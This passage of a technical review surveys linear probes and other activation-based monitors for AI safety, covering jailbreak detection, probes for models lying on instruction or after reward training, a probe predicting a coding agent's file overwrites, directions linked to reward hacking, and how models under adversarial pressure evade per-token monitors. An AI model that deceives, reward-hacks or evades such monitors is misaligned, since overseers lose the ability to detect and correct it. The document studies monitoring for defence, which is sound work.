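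Sentinel uses the scores to choose whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both to a prompt. On jailbreaks that had previously worked, the success rate fell from 96% to 35%. On harmless requests that models had previously refused, the refusal rate fell from 89% to 56%. Adding a safety reminder to every prompt stopped slightly more jailbreaks but left the wrongful refusal rate at 85%. The average of the jailbreak success rate, the wrongful refusal rate and the refusal rate on ordinary requests was 30% using both scores, 35% using D alone and 38% using P alone.

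### Lies on instruction

Harmfulness is a property of the request, but detecting a lie requires information about the model's own answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", with instructions to answer truthfully, to answer deceptively, or neither. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama judged only 10% of simple affirmative statements correctly, compared with 97% under the truthful one.

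Linear probes on the residual stream at the last token before the answer predicted "True" or "False" under all three instructions. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains in the middle layers and that later layers produce the opposite word.

The probes alone cannot show whether the stream contains the truth, the planned answer or both. Under the deceptive instruction, the answer the model should give is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for one is a probe for the other with its sign reversed. The evidence is also weaker for varied, everyday claims, where the two largest directions of variation no longer separated true from false and the accuracy of Gemma's ordinary linear probe fluctuated from layer to layer.

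Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how this ambiguity can mislead a developer. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Let t be the truth, coded as +1 or −1, and let r be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The prescribed answer is then

p = t · r

In conversations with allies, the prescribed answer p equals the truth t, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. In conversations with rivals, p is the opposite of t, so the probe's AUC for p and its AUC for t must add up to 1.

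Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards for lying to rivals until it lied to them every time. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations could still read the truth from the last layer, with an AUC of 1.000 in each of three training runs. A probe trained only on ally conversations had an AUC of 0.006 on the same activations, and a developer who used only that probe might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. Since t = p · r, this is the XOR problem again. No linear probe could have recovered the truth if the stream had stored only p and r on separate axes, so the truth must have been linearly readable in its own right.

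This result is limited because the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a leftover copy of the input. In versions where the model had to work out the bit, no model deceived reliably. The better probe also had about twice as many training examples. A further experiment shows that a good validation score doesn't guarantee that a probe will generalize. On one version of the prompt, two probes both classified ally conversations perfectly, but their AUCs for the truth in rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986.

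### A file overwrite before the command exists

Actions are easier to label than lies because a computer can check what happened. *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash* (Sarfati, Goodfire) tests whether a probe can predict that a coding agent is about to change an existing file. The agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, is a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters. It worked on real bug reports and could change files only through shell commands. After each command, software compared the files with the originals. Across 300 sessions, 546 of the model's 7,914 commands changed or deleted a file that had existed at the start.

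This model has four parallel residual streams, which it merges into one vector at the input to each attention layer. Sarfati trained a linear probe on that vector at layer 35, at the token that opens a tool call, before the model has written any of the command. About nine in ten overwrites were Python scripts, as were many harmless commands, so Sarfati paired each overwrite with a harmless command of the same type from a similar point in another session.

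The probe had an AUC of 0.986 on code repositories that were not in its training data, and it ranked the overwrite above its harmless partner in 97.7% of pairs. More than half of the commands followed an empty reasoning section, which leaves a text monitor nothing to read. On those commands, the probe's AUC was still 0.978. Where the model had written some reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.994, against 0.893 for a language model that read the reasoning. At the chosen threshold, the probe flagged 93.8% of overwrites and 2.9% of the matched harmless commands.

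The pairing was essential because in an earlier experiment, where the model also had an editing tool, a probe reached 0.981, but predicting from the choice of tool alone gave 0.959.

The probe appears to detect an intention to edit an existing file. Most of its false alarms were attempted edits that failed, and it also flagged 60% of edits to files that the agent had created itself. Most of the 11 overwrites it missed were indirect, such as those made by running a script that the model had written several turns earlier. In these cases, the model may have represented the decision at earlier tokens, or it may not have represented the consequence at all.

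The task allowed all the overwrites. When the prompt forbade changes to existing files, the model made none in 2,110 commands. Sarfati therefore could not test whether the probe would detect a forbidden overwrite, the kind a monitor is meant to catch.

### A signal that training erases

Researchers have also found a signal that is readable in some models and nearly absent in others. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict how badly a model will do on the next token. A monitor can already get some of this information from the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any token, so the probe is useful only if it adds to that.

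Carmichael measured this with a partial correlation. Let s be the probe's score and ℓ the model's loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The calculation converts both to ranks, subtracts the parts ŝ and ℓ̂ that confidence and the length of the activation vector can predict, and correlates the remainders:

ρ = corr(s − ŝ, ℓ − ℓ̂)

In the smallest GPT-2, controlling for confidence reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, this control removed 60% of the correlation on average, so most of what the raw probes had detected was confidence. A stricter version, which also subtracts what a small neural network can predict about the loss from the final layer, left a correlation of 0.099 in GPT-2.

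This remainder is small but useful. When allowed to flag 20% of cases on other tasks, such as question answering, a probe trained on Wikipedia text caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a confidence monitor missed. The signal lies away from the dominant activity, as in V1. The ten largest directions of variation in GPT-2's activations account for 3.7% of the probe's direction. A probe on SAE features did worse than one on the raw stream, scoring 0.255 against 0.290.

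The clearest comparison comes from Pythia, a family of models trained at different sizes on the same data with nearly the same procedure.

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | ρ | ρ with the stricter control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
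| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The signal nearly vanishes in the two sizes with 24 layers and 16 heads, and again in a second 1.4B model trained on a deduplicated version of the data. All the other sizes have a ρ of about 0.21 or more.

The 1.4B model had the signal early on, with a ρ of 0.314 after 1,000 training steps. Around step 16,000 the signal dropped sharply in both the 1B and 1.4B models. It returned in the 1B model, but in the 1.4B model it returned only briefly, around step 64,000. Both models' predictions improved throughout.

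The study's title is stronger than its evidence. Only two of the eight Pythia sizes lost the signal, and a random choice of two sizes would pick this pair one time in 28. Both have 24 layers and 16 heads, and no other Pythia size has either, so the data cannot separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. Architecture also doesn't fully explain the results in other families. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and heads and the same stream width, but their ρ values are 0.093 and 0.313. Differences in training must account for at least part of that gap.

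### Hidden inside the layers, or not computed

The missing signal could still exist in a place or form that a linear probe on the residual stream cannot read. Carmichael ruled out the simplest possibilities. No layer of the affected Pythia models came close to the level of the other models. On a separate set of test texts, small nonlinear networks, which could have read a code like XOR, raised ρ only from 0.126 to 0.139 in the 410M model and from 0.129 to 0.172 in the 1.4B model.

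The study did not probe MLP hidden activations or attention patterns, so a layer might still compute the signal without writing it to the residual stream. The signal could remain in the MLP's output-null space, unused. If later layers had used it, it would have left a trace in the stream, but the probes found almost no trace there.

A simpler explanation is that these models stop computing an estimate of their own errors beyond what they express as confidence. Training rewards accurate predictions and does not require a separate error estimate. The models may also have merged the estimate with their confidence, so controlling for confidence would remove it. Fitting the same probe to the hidden activations of the 1B and 1.4B models would help distinguish these explanations from a hidden signal. If the 1.4B model's hidden activations gave a ρ near 0.25, the signal would be present inside the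 layers but hidden from a monitor on the stream. If they gave 0.1, a monitor inside the layers would detect no more than one on the stream, and a developer would need a separate model to estimate the errors.

The loss is also specific to the signal about prediction errors. Llama 3.1 8B is among the models that nearly lack this signal, yet Long and colleagues' probes could predict its answers when it was lying on instruction.

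### Readable but not used

A small example shows how a probe can succeed while missing the computation that drives behaviour. Suppose the stream stores the truth t of a statement, +1 or −1, along two axes:

x = (t, t)

Later layers read only the second axis to choose an answer. A probe with weights (1, 0) has an AUC of 1, but erasing the axis it reads would not change any answer. A probe with weights (½, ½), which standard training would favour because it keeps the weights small, gives the same scores on these texts. Now suppose that on a new kind of text the second axis holds −t, and the model lies. The first probe's score still matches the truth, so it doesn't show that the answer will be false. The second probe would score every such text 0.

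In real models, too, a probe can use many different directions. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated invented names from real ones with an AUC of 1.000, yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Two directions that each separated the names almost perfectly had a cosine similarity of 0.11. Adding the first to the stream made the model refuse less often and invent more. A third direction did make the model refuse, and its cosine similarity with the second was 0.12. The invented names may have been easy to detect because they sounded odd, but one attention head also separated obscure real places and things from well-known ones, with an AUC of 0.993.

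The final residual stream can contain a correct answer that the model does not give, so a monitor may find information there that is missing from the output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) assigned one word to each of two keys, separated the two with filler text, and asked for the word that belonged to the first key. Qwen2.5 3B often gave the other word. On those errors, a linear probe on the final residual stream recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

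Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because researchers know what the intermediate steps should be. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. With D for the digit's position, counting from 0 on the right, the answer is

y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, N / Bᴰ is 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and 15 modulo 16 is 15. The networks were right 99.8% of the time on new combinations of N and B. At the token for D, linear probes recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and N / Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96, where 1 means exact prediction. These results are consistent with the network following the formula step by step, but they don't prove that it does.

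Darade and Thorat then replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from the D token with those from another prompt.

| The other prompt differs only in | Original answer kept | Answer switched to the other prompt's |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.8% |

The answer positions read only D from that token. If they were reading the quotient N / Bᴰ, a different N or B would have changed the answer. A search for the attention links that mattered found that the networks bring N, B and D to the answer positions mostly by separate routes and combine them there, though Darade and Thorat did not fully work out how. Probes could already recover much of the quotient from untrained networks, so its presence was partly a by-product of mixing the inputs. A monitor reading the quotient from that token would have passed every accuracy test, even though the network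 did not pass the quotient from there to the answer positions.

The evidence on deception is mixed. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) reused the truth probe from Long and colleagues' experiment on Gemma 2 9B, with the deceptive instruction. Erasing the probe's whole direction from the stream changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model makes some use of that direction. They then used an SAE to find which parts of the direction matter.

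| Removed from the stream | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that rank high for both the probe and the model's output | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The features most aligned with the probe made up more than twice as much of the vector's length as the shared features, but removing the probe-aligned features changed half as many answers. In one test, removing the shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Removing the shared features therefore made the model less likely to answer "True", regardless of the facts, and did not make it more honest.

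Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing code that contains the expected test results. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same analysis on a probe for such code in Qwen3 8B, but 74% of the probe's signal lay in the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. An auditor who examined only SAE features would have missed most of that signal. The analysis did not settle whether the model uses it.

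*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) provides stronger evidence that a model uses the information readable in its residual stream. It followed a model through training and found three directions associated with later reward hacking. Each became readable within the first 100 steps, well before the model began to cheat consistently. Removing all three lowered the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding accuracy, which fell from 0.61 to 0.59. The removal also increased ordinary failures and suppressed some honest behaviour that depended on the evaluator. The directions therefore influence how the model responds to being graded in general, including whether it cheats.

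The method and layer that work best for detecting a behaviour may not be the best for changing it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B for deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression gave the best detectors, while the difference between the two classes' average activations gave the best steering directions. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. The best layer for steering could also be well before the best layer for detection, which would be expected if some probes detect a consequence of the decision rather than the decision itself.

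A monitor can work by reading a consequence or by-product, as long as that signal keeps occurring with the behaviour. Training on varied examples, like Jayabahu's mixture of allies and rivals, makes that more likely. Researchers can use interventions to test whether a model could change the behaviour without changing the probe's score.

### Goals and other untested cases

Researchers have tested probes for harmful requests, lies that models were instructed or rewarded to tell, sycophancy, high-stakes situations, reward hacking and imminent file changes. Nearly all of these probes concern the current text or the next action, though work on goals covers somewhat longer spans.

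Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, asked Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B to write programs with two to four listed subtasks. They summed the output of 122 attention heads at one token and added the resulting vector to a separate run where the model had to describe the operation. When the vector came from three tokens before the code for a subtask began, the description was right at least 90% of the time. They also took the vector from just before the code began and added it to a run on a program in another language, where the model carried out the same subtask in 96% of cases.

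Full residual-stream vectors did not work as a source for these descriptions. The goal could still be in the stream, because the outputs of the 122 heads are added into it. The test measured whether the model could describe a vector that the researchers had inserted, which is harder than classifying it with a trained probe. The heads' outputs were easier to use with the rest of the stream removed.

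Sen Sharma and colleagues also propose that the model repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with the program so far and works out what remains, rather than carrying a goal forward from token to token. If so, a monitor would have a new chance to read a goal in the prompt at every step. A goal acquired in training would have no such passage to reread, and this experiment does not indicate where it would be readable.

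Other experiments recover short plans. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a small nonlinear probe predicted a navigating agent's next move with 66% accuracy from activations recorded after the agent had reasoned. Activations from before the reasoning were more informative for plans of five or more moves. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that linear probes could read the current subgoal from the residual stream of a six-layer transformer trained on a grid world. Probes near the output layer became less accurate as the transformer trained longer, so a monitor of the last layer would have missed some of this information.

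None of these studies tested for a goal that lasts across conversations, such as gaining influence or avoiding replacement. A supervised probe needs labelled examples, and nobody has a collection of models known to have developed such goals on their own. The closest substitutes are models in which researchers have implanted a goal, like the one the Jacobian lens helped to expose.

The studies also did not train any model against a monitor. Jayabahu's models earned rewards for lying to rivals, but the reward did not depend on what a probe could read. Reinforcement learning can weaken probes even when it doesn't involve them. In one study Jayabahu cites, the average AUC of deception probes on new kinds of text fell to 0.376 after such training. In other work Jayabahu cites, models under direct adversarial pressure could often evade monitors that score each token separately, while probes that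 used the highest score or learned attention weights were harder to evade.

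## What reading inside the layers would add

Reading inside a layer is worthwhile only if a probe there detects something that an equally powerful probe on the residual stream misses. Few published experiments compare the two probes on the same task. Most of these comparisons use module updates, not the hidden activations or attention patterns that produce them.

### Comparisons of reading sites

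*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that clearly favours the residual stream. The task was to predict whether a model correctly answers questions about which objects are in a picture. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, a linear probe on the residual stream at the best layer had an AUC of 0.956, while a nonlinear classifier using features of the attention patterns in all 32 layers reached 0.725. The model still needed attention to answer, since hiding the most-attended 30% of the picture lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points.

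This test of attention patterns was weak because Mann and colleagues averaged the attention of all heads in a layer, then reduced the average to measures such as how concentrated it was. If a single head tracked whether the model had recognised the object, averaging would obscure its pattern. The stream probe's performance also varied between models, with an AUC of 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 for PaliGemma.

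In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder to compress attention patterns from models that complete Java code. They kept the heads separate, sorted each head's patterns into clusters, and used the clusters to predict whether a completion was correct. Accuracy ranged from about 55% to 70% across tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. Attention patterns therefore carry some information about errors, but without a residual-stream probe on the same tasks, we can't tell whether they add anything to what such a probe would find.

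*Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023), a master's thesis at MIT, concludes that the first layer of the MLP provides the best basis for linguistic concepts. Kearney took vectors from the stream and from module updates of a GPT-2 model, but did not probe the MLP's hidden activations. He measured the vectors along one direction at a time, choosing from sets such as the directions an MLP reads or the stream's coordinate axes. In the stream after the second attention layer, the best direction that the next MLP reads identified repeated tokens with 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for the best axis.

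The MLP offers four times as many directions to choose from as there are axes, which gives it an advantage when the best of each set is compared. That can't be the whole explanation, because the directions that the MLP writes are just as numerous and usually came second. However, a full linear probe on the stream can use any of these directions, so the thesis identifies useful directions in the stream but leaves open whether the hidden layer contains anything more.

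The strongest case for reading outside the residual stream on a safety task comes from He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained linear probes to detect conversations about biological and chemical weapons. Each probe read either the residual stream, the attention updates or the MLP updates, from all layers at once. They scored the probes from 0 to 100 using a version of the AUC that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives extra weight to the lowest rates.

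On chemical weapons, probes on MLP updates beat probes on the stream by 12 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 6.6 in Qwen3 8B and 10.9 in Gemma 2 9B. The probes in this test were trained on requests written by a language model, but the harmful test cases came from attempts to break a model's safeguards. On biological weapons, probes on the better of the two kinds of update led by only 1.5 to 3.6 points, and in Llama, probes on MLP updates did about 2 points worse than probes on the stream.

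These gains don't mean that the stream lacked the information. If x is the stream before an update and x″ the stream after it, the update is x″ − x. A probe that applies weights w to the update therefore gives the same score as one that reads both stream vectors:

w · update = w · x″ − w · x

A linear probe that receives the stream before and after every layer can reproduce any linear probe on the updates. But to do so it has to learn opposite weights for two nearly equal vectors, which is hard in a short training run. The updates probably made the signal easier to learn. That is still useful in practice, since an update has as many entries as a stream vector and takes about the same resources to read.

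Other safety comparisons show smaller differences. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), harmfulness probes on attention updates had an accuracy of 0.90 on familiar kinds of data and 0.65 on unfamiliar kinds, compared with 0.89 and 0.60 for probes on the stream. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found attention updates more informative about harmfulness than MLP updates. He and colleagues found the reverse for chemistry, so the best site to probe depends on the task. Testing the blind-spot argument requires comparing MLP hidden activations or attention patterns with the stream, and none of these safety studies did that.

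### An experiment to isolate a blind spot

Suppose a developer suspects that one MLP layer detects when a user asks for the password to someone else's account. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the developer can record six vectors at each token:

1. the stream before the MLP layer, x′ (4,096 numbers)
2. the MLP hidden activations, h (14,336 numbers)
3. the row-space part of h, which the down-projection W₂ writes out (4,096 dimensions)
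4. the null-space part of h, which W₂ maps to zero (10,240 dimensions)
5. the module update, W₂h (4,096 numbers)
6. the stream after the layer, x″ (4,096 numbers)

With W₂⁺ for the pseudoinverse, a matrix that reverses W₂ as far as possible, the two parts are

h_row = W₂⁺W₂h

h_null = h − h_row

The row-space part is W₂⁺ times the update, and each can be computed from the other with a fixed matrix, so a linear probe on either one can compute the same scores. If one probe does much better in practice, the difference comes from how the probes were trained, and the developer should fix the training before interpreting any other results.

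The probes should also have equal capacity. With 10,000 training examples, a linear probe on 14,336 hidden activations can normally fit even random labels, while a probe on 4,096 numbers almost never can. To remove this advantage, the developer can multiply the vectors from each site by a fixed random matrix that reduces each one to, say, 2,000 numbers, and tune the penalty on large weights separately for each site.

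A wide hidden layer can make combinations such as XOR linearly readable through its nonlinearity, even if its weights are random. As a second control, the developer therefore replaces the layer's up-projections with random matrices of the same size and probes the resulting hidden activations. As a further check, the developer can train a small nonlinear probe on x′.

The test data should differ from the training data in ways that matter in use, such as language, length and the kind of account. No conversation, or close variant of one, should appear in both sets. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) trained its supervised probes on 600 examples and tested them on 400 others, but some content appeared in both sets. The paper acknowledges that its results therefore don't measure generalisation to new content.

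Finally, the developer takes pairs of prompts that differ only in who owns the account, swaps the row-space part of h between the two runs, and checks whether the model's refusal changes. Swapping the null-space part must leave the output unchanged, so any change would reveal a bug in the code. Swapping the whole row-space part is safer than swapping a single trained direction, since Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping a single direction can produce an effect that the layer does not normally have.

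The main patterns of results have different meanings:

| Linear probes succeed on | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All six vectors | The property was already readable in the stream, so reading inside adds nothing. |
| Every vector except x′ | The layer makes the property readable and writes it out. The monitor should read the stream after this layer. |
| Only h and its null-space part | The layer discards the result. It may serve as a warning sign, but it can't affect behaviour. |
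| h, its row-space part and the update, but neither stream vector | Other activity in the stream obscures the write. The monitor should read the update. |
| h, and a random hidden layer equally well | This is a false alarm. The internal probe benefits from the width of the layer, and the model may not have learned to detect the property. |

If a probe on h works only on data like its training data, it has probably learned a shortcut. If a nonlinear probe on x′ performs as well as the probe on h, a monitor on the residual stream can do the same job.

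Only the fourth pattern would support the blind-spot argument, and only if the swap changed the model's behaviour and both linear and nonlinear probes also failed on the stream at later layers. Even then, the monitor would not need to read the hidden activations, because everything in them that can affect behaviour is in the update. For MLP layers, the best addition to a stream monitor is therefore a probe on the updates.

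The experiment has to be different for attention, because the update does not determine the attention pattern. The developer would compare probes on the stream at both positions, on the attention weight between them, on the update, and on the stream afterwards. The intervention would change the attention weights but not the values. A blind spot would be a condition, like the rhyme between "dream" and "gleam", that changes what the model does and can be read from the attention weight but not from the update or the later stream. A probe that receives both positions might still recover the condition by multiplying readings from the two.

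### The cost of monitoring

With 32 attention heads and 8,000 positions, the last token has 32 × 8,000 = 256,000 attention weights in each layer. A linear probe that reads all of these weights performs one multiplication for each.

| Site | Numbers per token and layer | Memory at 2 bytes each | Relative to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream or module update | 4,096 | 8 kB | 1 |
| MLP hidden activations | 14,336 | 29 kB | 3.5 |
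| Attention patterns at position 8,000 | 256,000 | 512 kB | 62.5 |

The added arithmetic is small in every case. One block of Llama 3.1 8B performs over 200 million multiplications per token, so even a probe on all the attention weights would add only about 0.1%. Getting the weights takes more computation. Fast attention software computes the attention pattern in pieces and never stores the whole pattern, so a monitor may have to recalculate it. Each query-key score takes 128 multiplications in this model, so 256,000 scores take about 33 million, or roughly 12% of the block's own work at that position.

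The storage needed for attention weights grows with the square of the text's length. Since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, an 8,000-token text has about one billion attention weights per layer, which take up 2 GB, compared with 66 MB for the residual stream. A developer could reduce this by recording only the total attention each head gives to a few marked stretches of text, such as the system prompt or the latest tool result. Five stretches would require 160 numbers per token and layer, but the totals would not show which word within a stretch a head had attended to.

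A more elaborate reader can require more computation than the model it monitors. The encoder that Katzy and colleagues use has 101 million parameters and must process each head's attention pattern separately. Their 15-billion-parameter model has 1,920 heads, and a rough count of multiplications suggests that encoding all the patterns takes nearly twice as much computation as running the model on the same 256 tokens.

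Probes on the stream or on updates need much less compute. The linear probe from He and colleagues reads every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with about 262,000 parameters, while the fine-tuned classifier they compared it with adds about 90 million. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a probe that combined activations across tokens and layers detected toxic prompts slightly better than a separate classifier. The probe needed no second model, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 84.5 against the classifier's 82.2.

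*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) measured the time that probes add while a model generates text. Eight small neural-network probes on the residual stream of GPT-2 added 1.28 milliseconds per token on a laptop processor, about 2.7% of the time the model needed for a token. The effect on overall speed was too small to separate from normal variation. Khatri did not measure the overhead on the graphics processors that serve large models, where the model takes less time per token and the same probes would add a larger share of that time.

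Probes can run alongside the model without delaying it, but they may fall behind. Khatri tested a probe that took about twice as long as each model step. It skipped around half the tokens unless the model waited for it, which cut generation speed by 53%.

Reading from the intended site also takes care. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, each block of a Llama-type model returns the MLP update and the rest of the stream separately, and the next block adds them. Software that reads only the first output would send just the MLP update to a probe trained on the full stream. Khatri's tool adds the two outputs before passing them to the probe. It can supply probes with the stream or module updates, but not with MLP hidden activations or attention patterns.

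### Describing a layer from its weights

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weight matrices, rather than its activations, into simple pieces and finds which pieces the model needs for a given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) recovered known mechanisms in toy models this way. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to text by letting a piece matter at one occurrence of a word and not at another. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) then applied a new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a complete small language model.

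VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece c reads its input along one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact. Training then repeats four steps.

1. A separate network estimates the importance g_c of every piece at every token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential).
2. The method multiplies each piece by a factor between g_c and 1. Essential pieces stay intact, while the others may shrink or disappear. Some factors are random, and an adversarial search chooses others to do as much damage as possible.
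3. It runs the model with the altered weights and penalises any change in the predictions.
4. It also penalises high importance, pieces that are important on many tokens, and a large remainder.

The second step tests many combinations because removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces together can be misleading. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to count both as important.

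Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 were important at each token. With random factors, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training. VPD balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders when each method used its usual training objective, but not when the objectives matched.

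The decomposition is less reliable under a search for the most damaging factors. After 20 search steps, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal.

Simple checks can miss what an explanation leaves out. For the prompt "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. One explanation with only 14 pieces predicted the bracket correctly but failed completely when the researchers varied the omitted pieces. A fuller explanation included many more pieces.

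VPD is most relevant to blind spots because it can describe the conditions that attention heads compute. Leaving out the effect of distance between tokens, a head's score for positions i and j becomes

score = Σ_c Σ_k (V_c · xᵢ)(U_c · U_k)(V_k · xⱼ)

where c runs over pieces of the query matrix and k over pieces of the key matrix. The form is similar to Kamath and colleagues' query-key attribution, but the directions come from the weights.

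In the second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query piece that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and a key piece that responds to "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". The query piece responds to most such verbs but usually matters only after words like "it" or "there", so its activation alone would not show when it matters. The pair sometimes wrongly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Its effect is strongest in one head and weaker in a second, and most other query and key pieces also span several heads.

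If a safety-relevant condition had such a pair, a monitor could check it without reading attention patterns. It would compute V_k · x once for each token and store the result, then multiply it by V_c · x at later tokens. The two dot products would take about 8,000 multiplications per token, and combining them would take one more for each earlier token. As with query-key attribution, a large term would not guarantee that the head attends to that earlier token.

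VPD would also ignore activity in an MLP layer's output-null space, because it tests whether removing a piece changes the predictions. That avoids one kind of false alarm, but the test covers only the text used for the decomposition. If a trigger phrase never appears in that text, the method may not separate the mechanism that responds to the phrase from the rest of the weights, even though the weights always contain it.

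Scale is a more immediate limit. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tested VPD on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, and found it performed poorly on the two larger models. Its interpretability score fell from about 0.35 on GPT-2 to about 0.21 on Qwen3 8B, and changing the sparsity penalty made little difference.
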